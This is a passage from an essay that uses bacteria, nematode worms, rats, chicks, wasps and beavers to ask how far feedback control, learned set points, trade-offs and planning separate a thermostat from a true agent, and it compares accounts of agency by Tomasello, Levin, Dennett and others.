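Uri Alon and colleagues tested the model in living bacteria in 1999 by making the cells produce different amounts of the proteins. This altered the cells' usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt, but after a stimulus they still returned almost exactly to their pre-stimulus rate. The equation predicts that the return will be exact and that changing R will move the set point. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues identified the mechanism as an integral feedback loop. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* summarises this result.

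A return to baseline would on its own be much weaker evidence for integral feedback, because some systems adapt without it, for example through a feed-forward loop, as *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* notes. The stronger evidence for integral feedback in *E. coli* is that the return stays accurate when the amounts of protein change. Other species may differ, since Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, report that most bacteria have several versions of the *E. coli* proteins and more complex pathways. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* adds that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that nearly perfect adaptation might serve a cell well enough.

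### Food has no set point

When the concentration rises steadily, the bacterium's feedback loop is left with a lasting error, as the house with the integral controller was when the weather grew steadily colder. This error helps the cell find food.

Suppose R is 0.05 and B is 0.1 per second, so that the set point is 0.5, and each 1 per cent rise in concentration lowers the activity by 0.01. If the concentration jumps by 20 per cent and stays there, the activity falls to 0.3 but is nearly back at 0.5 after half a minute. If the concentration instead keeps rising by 2 per cent a second, the activity settles at 0.3 and stays there until the rise ends. A heating engineer would try to remove this lasting error, but in the bacterium it lengthens the runs for as long as the cell is going the right way. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the loop equivalently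 as a device that measures how fast its input is changing and smooths out the noise.

So the controlled variable is receptor activity. It passes Powers's test, because adding attractant lowers the activity and the cell restores it, whereas in mutants that can't add tags the effect lasts. In a swimming cell, however, the activity does not stay exactly at its set point. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that each turn changes what the cell will sense next, which can keep the receptors away from their resting state.

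Food concentration is not a controlled variable, because the cell has no set level to restore. A cell that has climbed from 10 units to 100 will go on to 200 if it can still detect a rise. It isn't tracking nourishment as such either, since Julius Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. The cell does steer in the weak sense, because it reaches the source from many starting points and after many wrong turns. But a thermostat is a poor model of how the cell reaches food, though a good one of how its receptors stay sensitive.

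### Two ways for a worm to follow a smell

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, lives in rotting fruit and plant stems, and eats bacteria. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections between nearly all of them. Laboratory worms are genetically almost identical, which makes their behaviour easier to compare.

Ward (1973), in *Chemotaxis by the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared the tracks of normal and mutant worms in gradients of salts and other attractants. He concluded that receptors in the head alone guide the worm. It therefore doesn't compare concentrations at its head and tail, and has to move to find out which way the concentration rises.

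One method resembles the bacterium's. A worm crawls forward in long runs, interrupted by bouts of sharp turns called pirouettes. Jonathan Pierce-Shimomura and colleagues found in 1999 that pirouettes become more likely when the concentration is falling and less likely when it is rising. The new direction isn't wholly random, however. *A multi-animal tracker for studying complex behaviors* reports that worms that were off course before a pirouette tended to change direction more, while those already heading for the source roughly kept their heading.

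The other method is gradual steering. The worm swings its head from side to side as it crawls, sampling the concentration on both sides, and its path curves towards the higher concentration. *Microfluidic Devices for Analysis of Spatial Orientation Behaviors in Semi-Restrained Caenorhabditis elegans* reports experiments on worms held in a small chip with their heads free to swing. The experimenters alternated between equal salt concentrations on both sides and a concentration of 10 millimolar on one side and 0.001 millimolar on the other. This let them measure how individual head swings responded, which earlier studies had only inferred from the worm's path.

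The two methods depend on partly different mechanisms. *Roles of the ClC chloride channel CLH-1 in food-associated salt chemotaxis behavior* reports that worms with a mutation steered very badly. When raised in salty surroundings, however, these worms biased their pirouettes about as well as normal worms did, which seems to be how they still found their way to high salt.

Gradual steering may itself be a feedback loop that controls the worm's heading. *Klinotaxis as a basic form of navigation* (Martinez, 2014) describes two possible schemes. In one, the animal turns in proportion to the angle between its heading and the direction of the source. In the other, it moves so that the line from itself to the source always points in the same direction. In either scheme, the set point would be an angle rather than an amount of food.

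Salt is a more complicated case, because the direction a worm moves in depends on the concentration it remembers. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* (2025) reproduces this in a simulation. The simulated worm turns towards more salt by sensing slight changes in concentration as its head sweeps across the gradient. This suggests a small circuit is enough, though a simulation can't establish that the living worm uses the same one.

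### A remembered temperature

The worm most resembles a thermostat in how it responds to temperature. Hedgecock and Russell (1975), in *Normal and mutant thermotaxis in the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, raised worms at temperatures between 16 and 25 °C and then put them on a surface with a temperature gradient. The worms moved to the temperature at which they had been raised, then crawled along a line of constant temperature. Starved worms dispersed from that temperature instead. When worms were moved to a new temperature, their behaviour took several hours to adjust.

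*The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis* (2006) says that the worm's nervous system stores a learned set point, compares the current temperature with it, and measures the temperature gradient. A wall thermostat needs only the first two, because its heater always warms the room. The worm can't heat anything, so it needs the gradient to find which way is cooler.

Later work has supported the basic finding. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), researchers raised worms at 20 °C and released them, 80 to 150 at a time, on three different temperature gradients. The worms gathered near 20 °C on each.

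But worms respond to being too warm much more reliably than to being too cold. *The role of the AFD neuron* reports that worms above the set point crawl towards the cold, those near it follow a line of constant temperature, and those below it show no bias towards warm or cold. In the chip that measured head swings, 19 worms raised at 20 °C had 15 °C on one side and 25 °C on the other. Both sides were five degrees from the set point, yet the worms leaned towards 15 °C on average.

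Worms also set off towards the cold sooner than towards the warmth. In *Phase-dependent preference of thermosensation and chemosensation during simultaneous presentation assay* (2008), worms raised below room temperature started towards the cold at once, and this movement peaked after 20 to 40 minutes. Worms raised above room temperature didn't start towards the warmth for 20 to 30 minutes, and their movement peaked after 40 to 60.

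In 2003, *Distribution and movement of Caenorhabditis* made the more radical claim that fed worms don't seek their growth temperature at all. Earlier experimenters had often handled worms in liquid, which left some sluggish, so a worm might have stayed near 20 °C because it could hardly move. The new experiments used better handling and a gradient from about 9 to 29 °C. After an hour, 175 worms raised at 20 °C had spread fairly evenly from about 13 to 23 °C. Another 109 worms, from a second stock, spread from 15 to 23 °C. Within this range, individual worms moved up and down the gradient about equally often. Almost all of those that started above 23 °C moved down.

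The paper concluded that worms have a single drive, to avoid warmth. It suggested that worms near the warm edge of their range might leave tracks along lines of constant temperature because they crawl almost straight to avoid overshooting that edge. These tracks had seemed the best evidence that worms remember a temperature. The cold edge was harder to explain, since worms slow down and turn more often in the cold and may get stuck there.

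Worms sometimes seek warmth, so avoidance of it can't be the whole explanation. An analysis of 49 tracks in *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit* (2021) found that worms raised at 25 °C moved up a gradient from 19 to 23 °C, using both biased turning and gradual steering. Experimental conditions probably account for part of the disagreement. The 2019 review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* reports that the response depends on how steep the gradient is and whether the worm has been starved. The gradient in the 2003 experiments was about 1.4 degrees per centimetre, nearly twice as steep as in several earlier studies.

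Experiments on AFD, a pair of sensory neurons, help to explain the results. Calcium levels in AFD, a sign of activity, rise as it warms and fall as it cools, and its response depends on the temperature at which the worm has been living. According to the 2019 review, worms without AFD no longer follow lines of constant temperature, and their movements towards both warmth and cold are disrupted. In the 2018 experiments, worms without AFD moved towards the cold and didn't stop at 20 °C. Yet the 2003 paper found that worms can avoid warmth without AFD. These findings are consistent if other neurons can drive the worm towards the cold, while AFD holds the memory that normally stops it at the right place.

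The worm has a learned set point, but under many conditions it corrects for temperature in only one direction, like an air conditioner that cools the room above 20 °C and does nothing below. A test that only moved worms to colder places could easily miss the set point.

It is less clear why the worm returns to that temperature. It may remember the temperature as a sign of food, in which case it would be seeking the temperature as a means of finding food. The dispersal of starved worms supports this, but the 2003 experiments found no active avoidance of a temperature at which worms had starved, only a change in how widely they spread. *Genetic screens identified dual roles of microtubule-associated serine threonine kinase and CREB* (2022) says more cautiously that the worm's nervous system apparently compares past and present temperatures. That comparison is enough for a learned set point,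 whether or not food is involved.

### Choosing between two foods

A temperature set point doesn't determine how much of one food a worm would give up for another. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested this trade-off in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* by holding single worms at the border between two streams of bacteria. Worms grow quickly on the species in one stream and somewhat more slowly on the species in the other. Each worm could move its head between the streams, and electrodes recorded each pump, a swallowing contraction of the throat.

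Katzen and colleagues diluted each food to vary how many pumps a worm needed to swallow a given number of bacteria. Halving the density doubled the number of pumps. Each worm fed for 12 minutes at one of seven pairs of densities, with 6 to 28 worms per pair. The researchers tested both untrained worms and worms that had already lived with the two foods.

They then looked for choices that no consistent ranking could explain. Suppose that a worm using all its pumps could get either 4 units of the better food or 8 of the poorer one in one chip, and either 8 of the better or 4 of the poorer in another. If it eats 4 units of the better food in the first chip, it has passed up 4 units of the poorer food, which it could have had using half its pumps. Assuming more food is always better, it must rank 4 units of the better food above 4 of the poorer. If it then eats 4 units of the poorer food in the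 second chip, the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. Economists have proved that choices could come from maximising some utility function exactly when they contain no such contradictions, including indirect ones that run through several choices.

The worms' average choices contained no contradictions. The more concentrated the better food was, the larger the share of their pumps they used on it, and when it was dilute enough they used most of their pumps on the poorer food. Katzen and colleagues also simulated 100 million data sets with the same amount of random variation and found no contradictions in those either.

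However, Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would pass this test 87 per cent of the time. On a harder test with 11 pairs of prices, random choosers would pass only 6 per cent of the time, while, judging by their observed tendencies, the real worms would pass at least 98 per cent of the time. But no worm took the harder test. Each worm also faced only one pair of prices, so the result describes the average of many worms, and a single worm might not choose consistently.

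Katzen and colleagues also proved that a worm's choices will always be consistent if the share of pumps it uses on a food never falls when that food's yield per pump rises relative to the other's. The worms did this by keeping their heads longer in the food they preferred, not by pumping faster there. So the worm needs only a circuit that bends its head further towards the better side, and further still as the difference between the sides grows.

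Like the cellar's dehumidifier, the worm may trade one thing for another at a rate that no part of it stores. The rate may come from how strongly each smell affects its head bends. Katzen and colleagues tested whether a sensory neuron called AWC, which helps control those bends, represents value, but its activity matched neither utility nor any other measure of value they tried. Other neurons might still represent value.

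It also isn't clear what the worms were maximising. They ate some of both foods, but they would have fed almost entirely in one stream if they were maximising their intake of the better food, their total intake, or, on a simple estimate of what each food contributes, their growth. Perhaps mixing foods is useful to them, or perhaps a worm that is always swinging its head can't avoid swallowing some of each. A formula that economists use for human shoppers fits the choices well, but it has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only seven averages for each group, so the fit is only modest evidence of a common scale of value.

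### When the ranking breaks down

Worms can be inconsistent in which smells they prefer. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms in the centre of a dish with a different attractant on either side. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were various doses of seven attractants and a blank.

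For one set of three smells, the worms' preferences were circular. They preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can have circular preferences even when every member's are consistent, as the example of majority voting among needs showed. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. These worms now preferred diacetyl too, so they weren't a minority with a different ranking.

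Such circles were rare. Of the 243 sets of three attractants that Iwanir and colleagues could classify with confidence, only about 3 per cent were fully circular. In more than 85 per cent of pairs, the worms went to the attractant that drew them more strongly when offered alone.

The circular preference seems to arise because one smell interferes with another. When a moderate amount of diacetyl filled the dish, worms that normally approached trimethylthiazole avoided it. A background of trimethylthiazole did not change their attraction to diacetyl. We could remove the contradiction by treating trimethylthiazole in the presence of diacetyl as a different option, but redescribing options this way can make any choices look consistent, just as one can invent a utility function to fit any movement.

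Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, tested whether a third smell changes how worms choose between two others. If worms choose consistently, it shouldn't. Each dish held 200 to 400 worms, and most comparisons used six to eight repetitions. The third smell made no difference in most combinations.

The exceptions, where the third smell disturbed the choice, occurred when the neurons that detect the favourite also detected the third smell, but those that detect the second choice did not. For example, adding butanone weakened the worms' preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine. A spot with both butanone and benzaldehyde attracted more worms than benzaldehyde alone, so butanone wasn't making benzaldehyde unpleasant. The effect was stronger and appeared at lower concentrations in mutants with two copies of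 the neuron that detects butanone.

Both groups of researchers trace the worms' inconsistent choices to the neurons that detect the smells. Those neurons may also explain the consistent choices. If the neurons for two smells don't interfere with each other, a worm that simply heads for the stronger signal will appear to have a stable ranking. Its behaviour would then amount to a preference in Spurrett's loose sense only if some inner state represented the values of its options, and these experiments don't show one.

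### Effort, hunger and danger

Food can also take effort to eat. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) used an antibiotic to grow bacteria into long filaments that are harder to swallow. The filaments contained as much protein, fat and carbohydrate as normal bacteria. When a poison paralysed worms at the first patch they reached, the worms showed no preference, so the two foods were about equally attractive from a distance. The researchers then removed the poison and let worms explore a small T-shaped maze for an hour, with normal bacteria in one arm and filaments in the other.

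| Density of filaments (normal bacteria = 1) | Mazes | Preference index | Split of worms, normal to filaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 137 | 0.10 | 55 to 45 |
| 1.5 | 106 | 0.03 | 51.5 to 48.5 |
| 2.0 | 73 | −0.17 | 41.5 to 58.5 |

At equal densities the worms slightly preferred the normal bacteria, and when the filaments were at double the density they preferred those. At 1.5 times the density they showed no significant preference, so Millet and colleagues inferred that the extra effort reduces the value of the filaments by a third. They predicted that worms would also be indifferent at two other pairs of densities in the same ratio, and found no significant preference in 120 and 132 mazes. This is good evidence that density can compensate for effort, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio, because the preferences were small and the experiments could easily have missed one half the size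 of the preference at equal densities.

As in the feeding chip, the mechanism seems simple. Worms left patches of filaments more often than patches of normal bacteria, which is enough to make more worms collect on the normal food without any worm having to compare the two patches.

Hunger changes how much danger a worm will accept. In 2016, Ghosh and colleagues surrounded worms with a ring of liquid concentrated enough to dry them out, and put the smell of food on the other side. Hungry worms were more willing to cross. In well-fed worms, a neuron deeper in the circuit makes the sensory neurons that detect the ring more sensitive, and hunger suppresses this effect.

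This is more flexible than a fixed order of priority. It is close to Keramati and Gutkin's formula, since the value of reaching food depends on how much the animal needs it. But the worm seems to do this by turning one signal down, much as lowering the gain of the humidity loop would shift the balance in the cellar.

### Memory without evidence of planning

Worms also learn which foods are good. Newly hatched worms gather equally on the two foods that Katzen and colleagues used, and come to prefer the better one over about a day. Adults that had lived with both foods preferred the better one more strongly than untrained adults did, even when a poison stopped them at the first patch they reached. They must have chosen by smell, based on what they had eaten earlier. Training had no detectable effect on mutants with low levels of dopamine, although these mutants spent as much time on food as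 normal worms.

This kind of memory already serves partly as prediction. A worm can learn to avoid an attractive smell it has met without food, so that it responds to the smell before going hungry again. The animals that learned to warm themselves before an alcohol injection did something similar. Neither case requires the animal to predict the effects of its own actions. Training strengthened AWC's response to the switch from the better food to the poorer one, and a stronger signal could make a worm turn back sooner without the worm representing any alternative.

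The temperature circuit does use information about the worm's own movements. In the 2021 experiments on worms seeking warmth, a signal about whether the worm was moving forward fed back to a neuron that receives input from AFD. This helped the worm keep going despite small fluctuations in temperature. Larger animals use such signals, called corollary discharge, to predict what they will sense when they move. In the worm, the experiments show only that the signal helps sustain movement already under way.

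Unlike a wall thermostat, the worm therefore has a learned set point and memory, and makes trade-offs, but the experiments don't show that it has a world model or plans. The psychologist Michael Tomasello denies that it is an agent. One could test whether the worm adapts to the effects of its own actions, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent, by connecting the feeding chip's valves to a camera. Whenever the worm bent its head towards one food, the streams would swap and deliver the other. A worm that adapted would learn to bend towards the poorer smell to get the better food. The worm would probably fail, since Millet and colleagues report that *C. elegans* can't be expected to learn even to press a lever for a reward.

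## From reflex to the pursuit of an outcome in other animals

Rats readily learn to press a lever for food. A rat might press because it knows that pressing brings food and it wants food now, or because the sight of the lever sets off a movement that food has often followed. The behaviour looks the same either way, so psychologists devised experiments to tell the two explanations apart.

### What an action causes and what its outcome is worth

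Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, psychologists who study learning in animals, call an action goal-directed if it depends on combining knowledge of what the action causes with the present value of that outcome. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adds that an animal can fail to meet this definition because it lacks either kind of information or cannot combine the two. This strict sense of goal-directedness requires much more than steering, which a thermostat can do without any record of what its heater causes.

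To test causal knowledge, experimenters break the connection between the action and the food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then receives the same food whether or not it presses. Suppose a press in any given second used to bring a pellet 5 per cent of the time, and seconds without a press brought nothing. The experimenters now deliver a pellet in 5 per cent of the seconds without a press too. Pressing brings a pellet as often as before but no longer makes one more likely, and animals press less.

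Free food might also slow a rat down just by filling its stomach. Experimenters can check this by teaching the rat two actions that earn different foods, then giving it only one of those foods for free. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned to press a lever and push a tilting device, which let the researchers test the same animals for causal knowledge and sensitivity to value.

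*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) tested whether rats that press a lever for food take account of the food's value to them. Hungry rats got one kind of food for pressing the lever and another kind for free. The experimenters made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food. They then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered food. The rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

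Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Because no food arrived during the test, the rats couldn't learn by pressing that the lever now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought these pellets and that these pellets were now bad. A rat with only a tendency to press in that box would have kept pressing.

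Later experiments suggest that rats learn how much they value a food in their current state largely by eating it in that state. This complicates Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which an outcome's value follows directly from the body's deficits, because a rat may also need to learn how much it values a food when full or ill.

### How an action becomes a habit

Practice can make an animal repeat an action even after its outcome has lost its value. In 1982 Adams reported an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for food that later made them ill. Rats that had earned only 100 pellets before the illness then pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 did not. The longer-trained rats had acquired a habit, meaning that the lever triggered pressing regardless of what it would bring.

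Long practice doesn't always have this effect. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reported the opposite. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), rats had to make a certain number of presses for each reward, and their goal-directed control seemed to grow stronger with training.

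Dickinson suggested that habits form when an animal experiences little connection between how fast it works and how much food it earns. This can happen when food becomes available only after a certain time, so that extra lever presses earn almost nothing, or when a practised rat always presses at about the same speed and so never finds out that pressing more slowly would earn less. If he is right, habit formation depends less on how many times the rat has pressed than on what it has learned from pressing.

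When experimenters damaged the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, rats remained sensitive to the food's value even after training that would normally produce a habit. This suggests that habits probably depend on a separate mechanism and aren't just a weakened form of goal-directed action.

A thermostat is in one respect more flexible than a rat with a habit. If someone turns the dial from 20 °C to 12 °C while the room is at 16 °C, the heater goes off at once, without first having to overheat the room a few times. This is only a rough counterpart to devaluation, because turning the dial replaces the target and the thermostat uses no memory of what heating does. The thermostat clearly fails the test of causal knowledge, since it keeps the heater on even when the heater has begun to cool the room.

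Passing both tests doesn't require elaborate reasoning either. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that learned associations can capture the way people act on beliefs and desires. The thought of food could remind an animal of the action that previously produced it. Or the animal could think of a possible action, recall its outcome and act if the outcome is good. An animal that did this for two actions before choosing would be planning in a small way, though its world model might consist of two remembered links between actions and outcomes.

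### The chick that had to walk away from its food

If approaching food were goal-directed in the strict sense, an animal should stop approaching when this drives the food away. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested this with 40 hungry cockerel chicks, four days old when training began. The chicks learned to eat from a cup in a long, narrow alley. Light sensors then tracked each chick as it walked, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved half as far as the chick for 20 of them and twice as far for the other 20.

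If a cup moves in the same direction as a chick but half as far, a chick that starts 7.6 cm away has to walk 15.2 cm to reach it. If the cup moves twice as far as the chick, every centimetre the chick walks towards it widens the gap by a centimetre, so the chick can reach it only by walking 7.6 cm the other way while the cup catches up from behind.

For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved. The other half walked inside a bottomless box that moved with the cup, so everything they could see moved. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and Hershberger counted a trial as a success if the chick reached the cup within a minute.

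| What moved | Success when it moved half as far as the chick | Success when it moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Everything the chick could see | 94% | 22% |

When Hershberger switched the motor off, all four groups reached the stationary cup in at least 96 per cent of trials, so the unsuccessful chicks could walk and wanted to eat. Half of the chicks in the reversed box never mastered even the shortest distance. The more active ones chased the cup to the end of the alley, where a safety switch interrupted the trial, up to five times in the minute allowed.

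The chicks with only a moving cup had some help, because the walls stayed still and a piece of glittering tape marked the place where chick and cup would meet. At first they all learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. But as they improved, they began to turn towards the cup too early. Once they had turned they drove it away, and their success rate fell again. They walked up and down the alley after the cup, sometimes lunging at it as if it were prey.

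One chick in the reversed box, Chick No. 3, failed only 6 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its head up and stepped sideways until the tape was in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. If it misjudged the moment, it chased the cup away like the others, but soon went back to sidestepping.

By Dickinson's standard, most of these chicks were not goal-directed when they approached the cup. They had up to 100 trials to learn that walking towards the cup made it recede, but they still walked towards it. The consequences of walking seem to have had little effect on whether they did it. They would also fail the test of Kenton and colleagues, who ask whether a system changes its policy when its actions have different effects.

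Hershberger drew a different conclusion, based on William Powers's theory that animals act to control what they perceive. As a chick walks towards a cup, the image of the cup grows in its eye. On this reading, the chick selects which image should grow, and a feedback loop moves its legs to make that happen. The apparatus reversed the effect of walking on the image. This turned negative feedback into positive feedback, so each correction increased the error. On the same reading, the chick had a goal throughout but did not directly control its leg movements.

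These readings are compatible because one describes what the chick's approach lacks and the other describes how it works. Feedback explains why the control chicks did so well. A chick that walked only the 7.6 cm it first saw would have stopped with the cup still 3.8 cm ahead, but a chick guided by the image would keep walking until it reached the cup. The experiment is weaker evidence that the chick controls the size of the image. The cup did recede, so a chick controlling its actual distance from the cup would have run after it in the same way. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require enlarging the image without bringing the cup nearer.

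Chicks may still be able to move away from something in order to reach it. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) found that chicks could get round a barrier when it hid most of the view and the goal was far away. The goal was a group of cagemates, whose calls might have guided the chicks, so this isn't clear evidence of planning. Hershberger's birds were also very young and had done little walking elsewhere. He accepts that a system able to reorganise its own loops could correct for the reversal, but his chicks didn't do so in ten days. In his view, even Chick No. 3 had found a way round the reversed loop without repairing it.

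### The wasp that repeated herself

In 1879 (English translation 1915), the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that behaves much like a thermostat with a stuck thermometer. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He repeated this forty times and got the same result.

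Fabre then repeated the experiment on another colony of the same species. There a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions, and dragged the cricket straight in without another inspection.

Many later versions of the story leave out the second colony. An engineer retold it this way, and computer scientists passed his version on. Fred Keijzer traced this history in *The Sphex Story* (2013), which takes its title from the wasp's scientific name. He found that Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made the anecdote famous as an illustration of how mechanical insects are, although wasps had given mixed results since Fabre. Without the second colony, the story supports a claim about insects in general that Fabre's own observations contradict.

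Yudkowsky and Soares discuss both colonies. They say the wasp that broke the pattern behaves as though she can learn from experience. She seems to generalise from "this policy failed last time" to "it will probably fail again", and finds a new behaviour that deals with the problem. They see this as the main difference between pursuing an end and following a script.

They don't claim to know what was happening in the wasp's brain. She might have been following a slightly less rigid set of rules, including one for skipping a step that keeps failing. It would be strange if two colonies of one species differed greatly in intelligence, so perhaps all these wasps can learn and the first colony had a blind spot in this one situation. They couldn't find a neuron count for the species, but honeybees are smaller and have about a million neurons.

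An even simpler possibility is that the wasp's urge to inspect weakens each time until she skips the inspection, just as many animals respond less and less to a stimulus that keeps recurring. She wouldn't need to represent the cricket's disappearance or connect it with her visit to the burrow. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting some wasps inspect repeatedly without moving the cricket. If they also began to skip the inspection, the change would have little to do with failure.

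In the first colony, only the order of the steps was rigid. The wasp still steered, since each time it found the cricket in its new place and brought it back to the entrance.

### A beaver repairing its dam

As the next step, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a beaver repairing a leak. They suggest that it may treat the leak as something to stop by whatever means work. It may picture the effect of adding twigs in a certain place and set itself the smaller goal of fetching some. If the twigs turn out to be rotten, it may expect similar ones to break and look for others. They contrast this with a spider, which has perhaps fifty thousand neurons for everything it does and probably builds its web by following something closer to a list of instructions.

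The beaver example illustrates how a world model, planning and learning work together, but it is not evidence that beavers have them. Yudkowsky and Soares call it speculation and expect beaver experts to object that it underestimates the animal. An experiment from the 1960s suggests that it may also overestimate some of what beavers do. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water to captive beavers, and they piled building material against the loudspeaker. Part of the repair work may therefore be a feedback loop that acts to quiet the sound of running water, which would normally stop the leak as well.

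Yudkowsky and Soares also give an evolutionary reason to expect planning to come in degrees. Brains use a lot of energy, so if extra flexibility brought no benefit until an animal reached human intelligence, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's. This is a reasonable argument that the benefits of larger brains outweighed their energy use along the way. It is weaker evidence that those benefits came from planning, because a mouse also has more muscles to coordinate, a larger body to regulate and more to remember than a spider does.

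### Where the accounts of agency draw the line

Michael Tomasello gives feedback control a larger role than anyone else discussed here except Powers. He describes agency as a hierarchy of feedback systems, each with a goal and a way of perceiving and comparing what it perceives with that goal. Spinuzzi's *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency* (2023) reports that Tomasello considers this the only possible model for flexible, intelligent behaviour. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, a blog post about Tomasello's book, uses a thermostat to explain the model.

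Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, proposes that four types of agency arose one after another on the way to modern humans. Early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, and early mammals became intentional ones. Rational agency appeared with the early apes, and the first humans added a kind that they could share. He uses living animals as models for the extinct ones. A lizard, for example, makes a series of go or no-go decisions. It charges when it spots a cricket, and if a snake appears, it stops eating and runs.

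On this account, a squirrel can consider two actions at once. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* describes one that sees a nut on a lower branch, looks at the trunk, and looks back at the nut. Tomasello takes it to be comparing a jump with a climb. The blog warns that people may read human thoughts into such behaviour, and a squirrel might well look twice just to judge a distance. To show that it compares routes, an experimenter would have to change what it knows about one of them, as Adams and Dickinson changed what rats knew about a food.

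At the top of the scale, two people can share a goal. In *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, Kling quotes Tomasello, who describes this as a feedback control system that people create together. If a chimpanzee gets her reward before her partner does, she takes it and leaves, while a young child stays until her partner has a reward too.

Tomasello places *C. elegans* below animals that pursue goals, as one that only responds to stimuli. According to emptywheel, his reason is that with so few neurons the worm could hardly have a goal or pursue one flexibly. This is hard to reconcile with a model based on the thermostat, which has no neurons. If a goal is whatever a feedback system compares its perception with, the worm's remembered temperature is a goal.

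Tomasello must therefore be excluding the worm because it lacks flexibility. The introduction to *Die Evolution des Handelns*, the German edition of his book (Tomasello, 2024), supports this reading. He argues that an anthill or a web can be more complex than anything a mammal makes, but that evolution controls most of that behaviour and the individual controls little. He still allows ants, spiders and bees a few decisions of their own. A worm that crosses a dangerous barrier when hungry but stays put when well fed seems to be making the same kind of go or no-go decision as the lizard. The worm's mechanism seems simple, but the lizard's decision must have some mechanism too.

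In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin places machines, animals and people on a single scale instead of drawing such a line. He orders them by the most effective way to change what they do. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts. A thermostat needs only a new set point, and the person setting it needn't know how it works. One can train a dog with rewards and give a person reasons. The thermostat is low on this scale, which applies equally to cells and growing tissues.

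Dennett found no sharp break between thermostats and believers, but in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) he divided creatures into four kinds by how they find out what to do. Darwinian creatures act as their inherited design determines, and natural selection removes the bad designs. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat those that are rewarded. Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in an inner model, so a bad idea can fail without killing them. Gregorian creatures, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, such as words.

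In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about AI assistants, Ferreira (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum for an agent. An agent must have at least some perception, intent, constraint, feedback and ability to weigh what matters at the moment. Above that minimum, agency comes in degrees. Ferreira grants that feedback explains how a system pursues an active target, but argues that it can't explain which of several targets should become active.

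That is a fair description of the wall thermostat, which never has to choose between targets. But "at least in part" leaves the minimum unclear. The cellar controller that balances warmth against damp gives each some weight, and those weights determine what it does. Ferreira would probably answer that the controller applies a fixed rule and doesn't judge the situation as a whole. The line then depends on how many considerations a rule must include before applying it counts as judgement, which is again a question of degree.

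### Whether one scale can hold all the additions

Some of these disagreements are only about the word "agent". Levin and Ferreira could agree on everything a thermostat does and lacks, and still label it differently. "Goal-directed" causes similar confusion. Tomasello applies the term to lizards, but according to Spinuzzi, an understanding of how actions cause outcomes first appears in his scheme with mammals. Dickinson's goal-directed rat therefore corresponds to Tomasello's intentional agent, one level above his goal-directed agents.

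The accounts disagree more substantially about what should rank a system higher. Babcock and McShea measure agency by the number and depth of the guiding fields nested inside a system. A rat doesn't lose any of that structure by practising a lever press, so on their account it should be as much of an agent after 500 pellets as after 100. On Dennett's scale, the same rat seems to act like a Popperian creature at first, because it rejects the press without having to try it, and like a Skinnerian one once the press is a habit.

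The next table shows that a system can also have one addition without another. It includes the earlier heating controller that keeps using whichever heater has warmed the room.

| System | Responds at once to a new target or value | Learns when its action stops working | Compares predicted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Controller that learns which heater works | Yes | Yes | No |
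| Most chicks facing the reversed cup | Not tested | Not within ten days | No sign of it |
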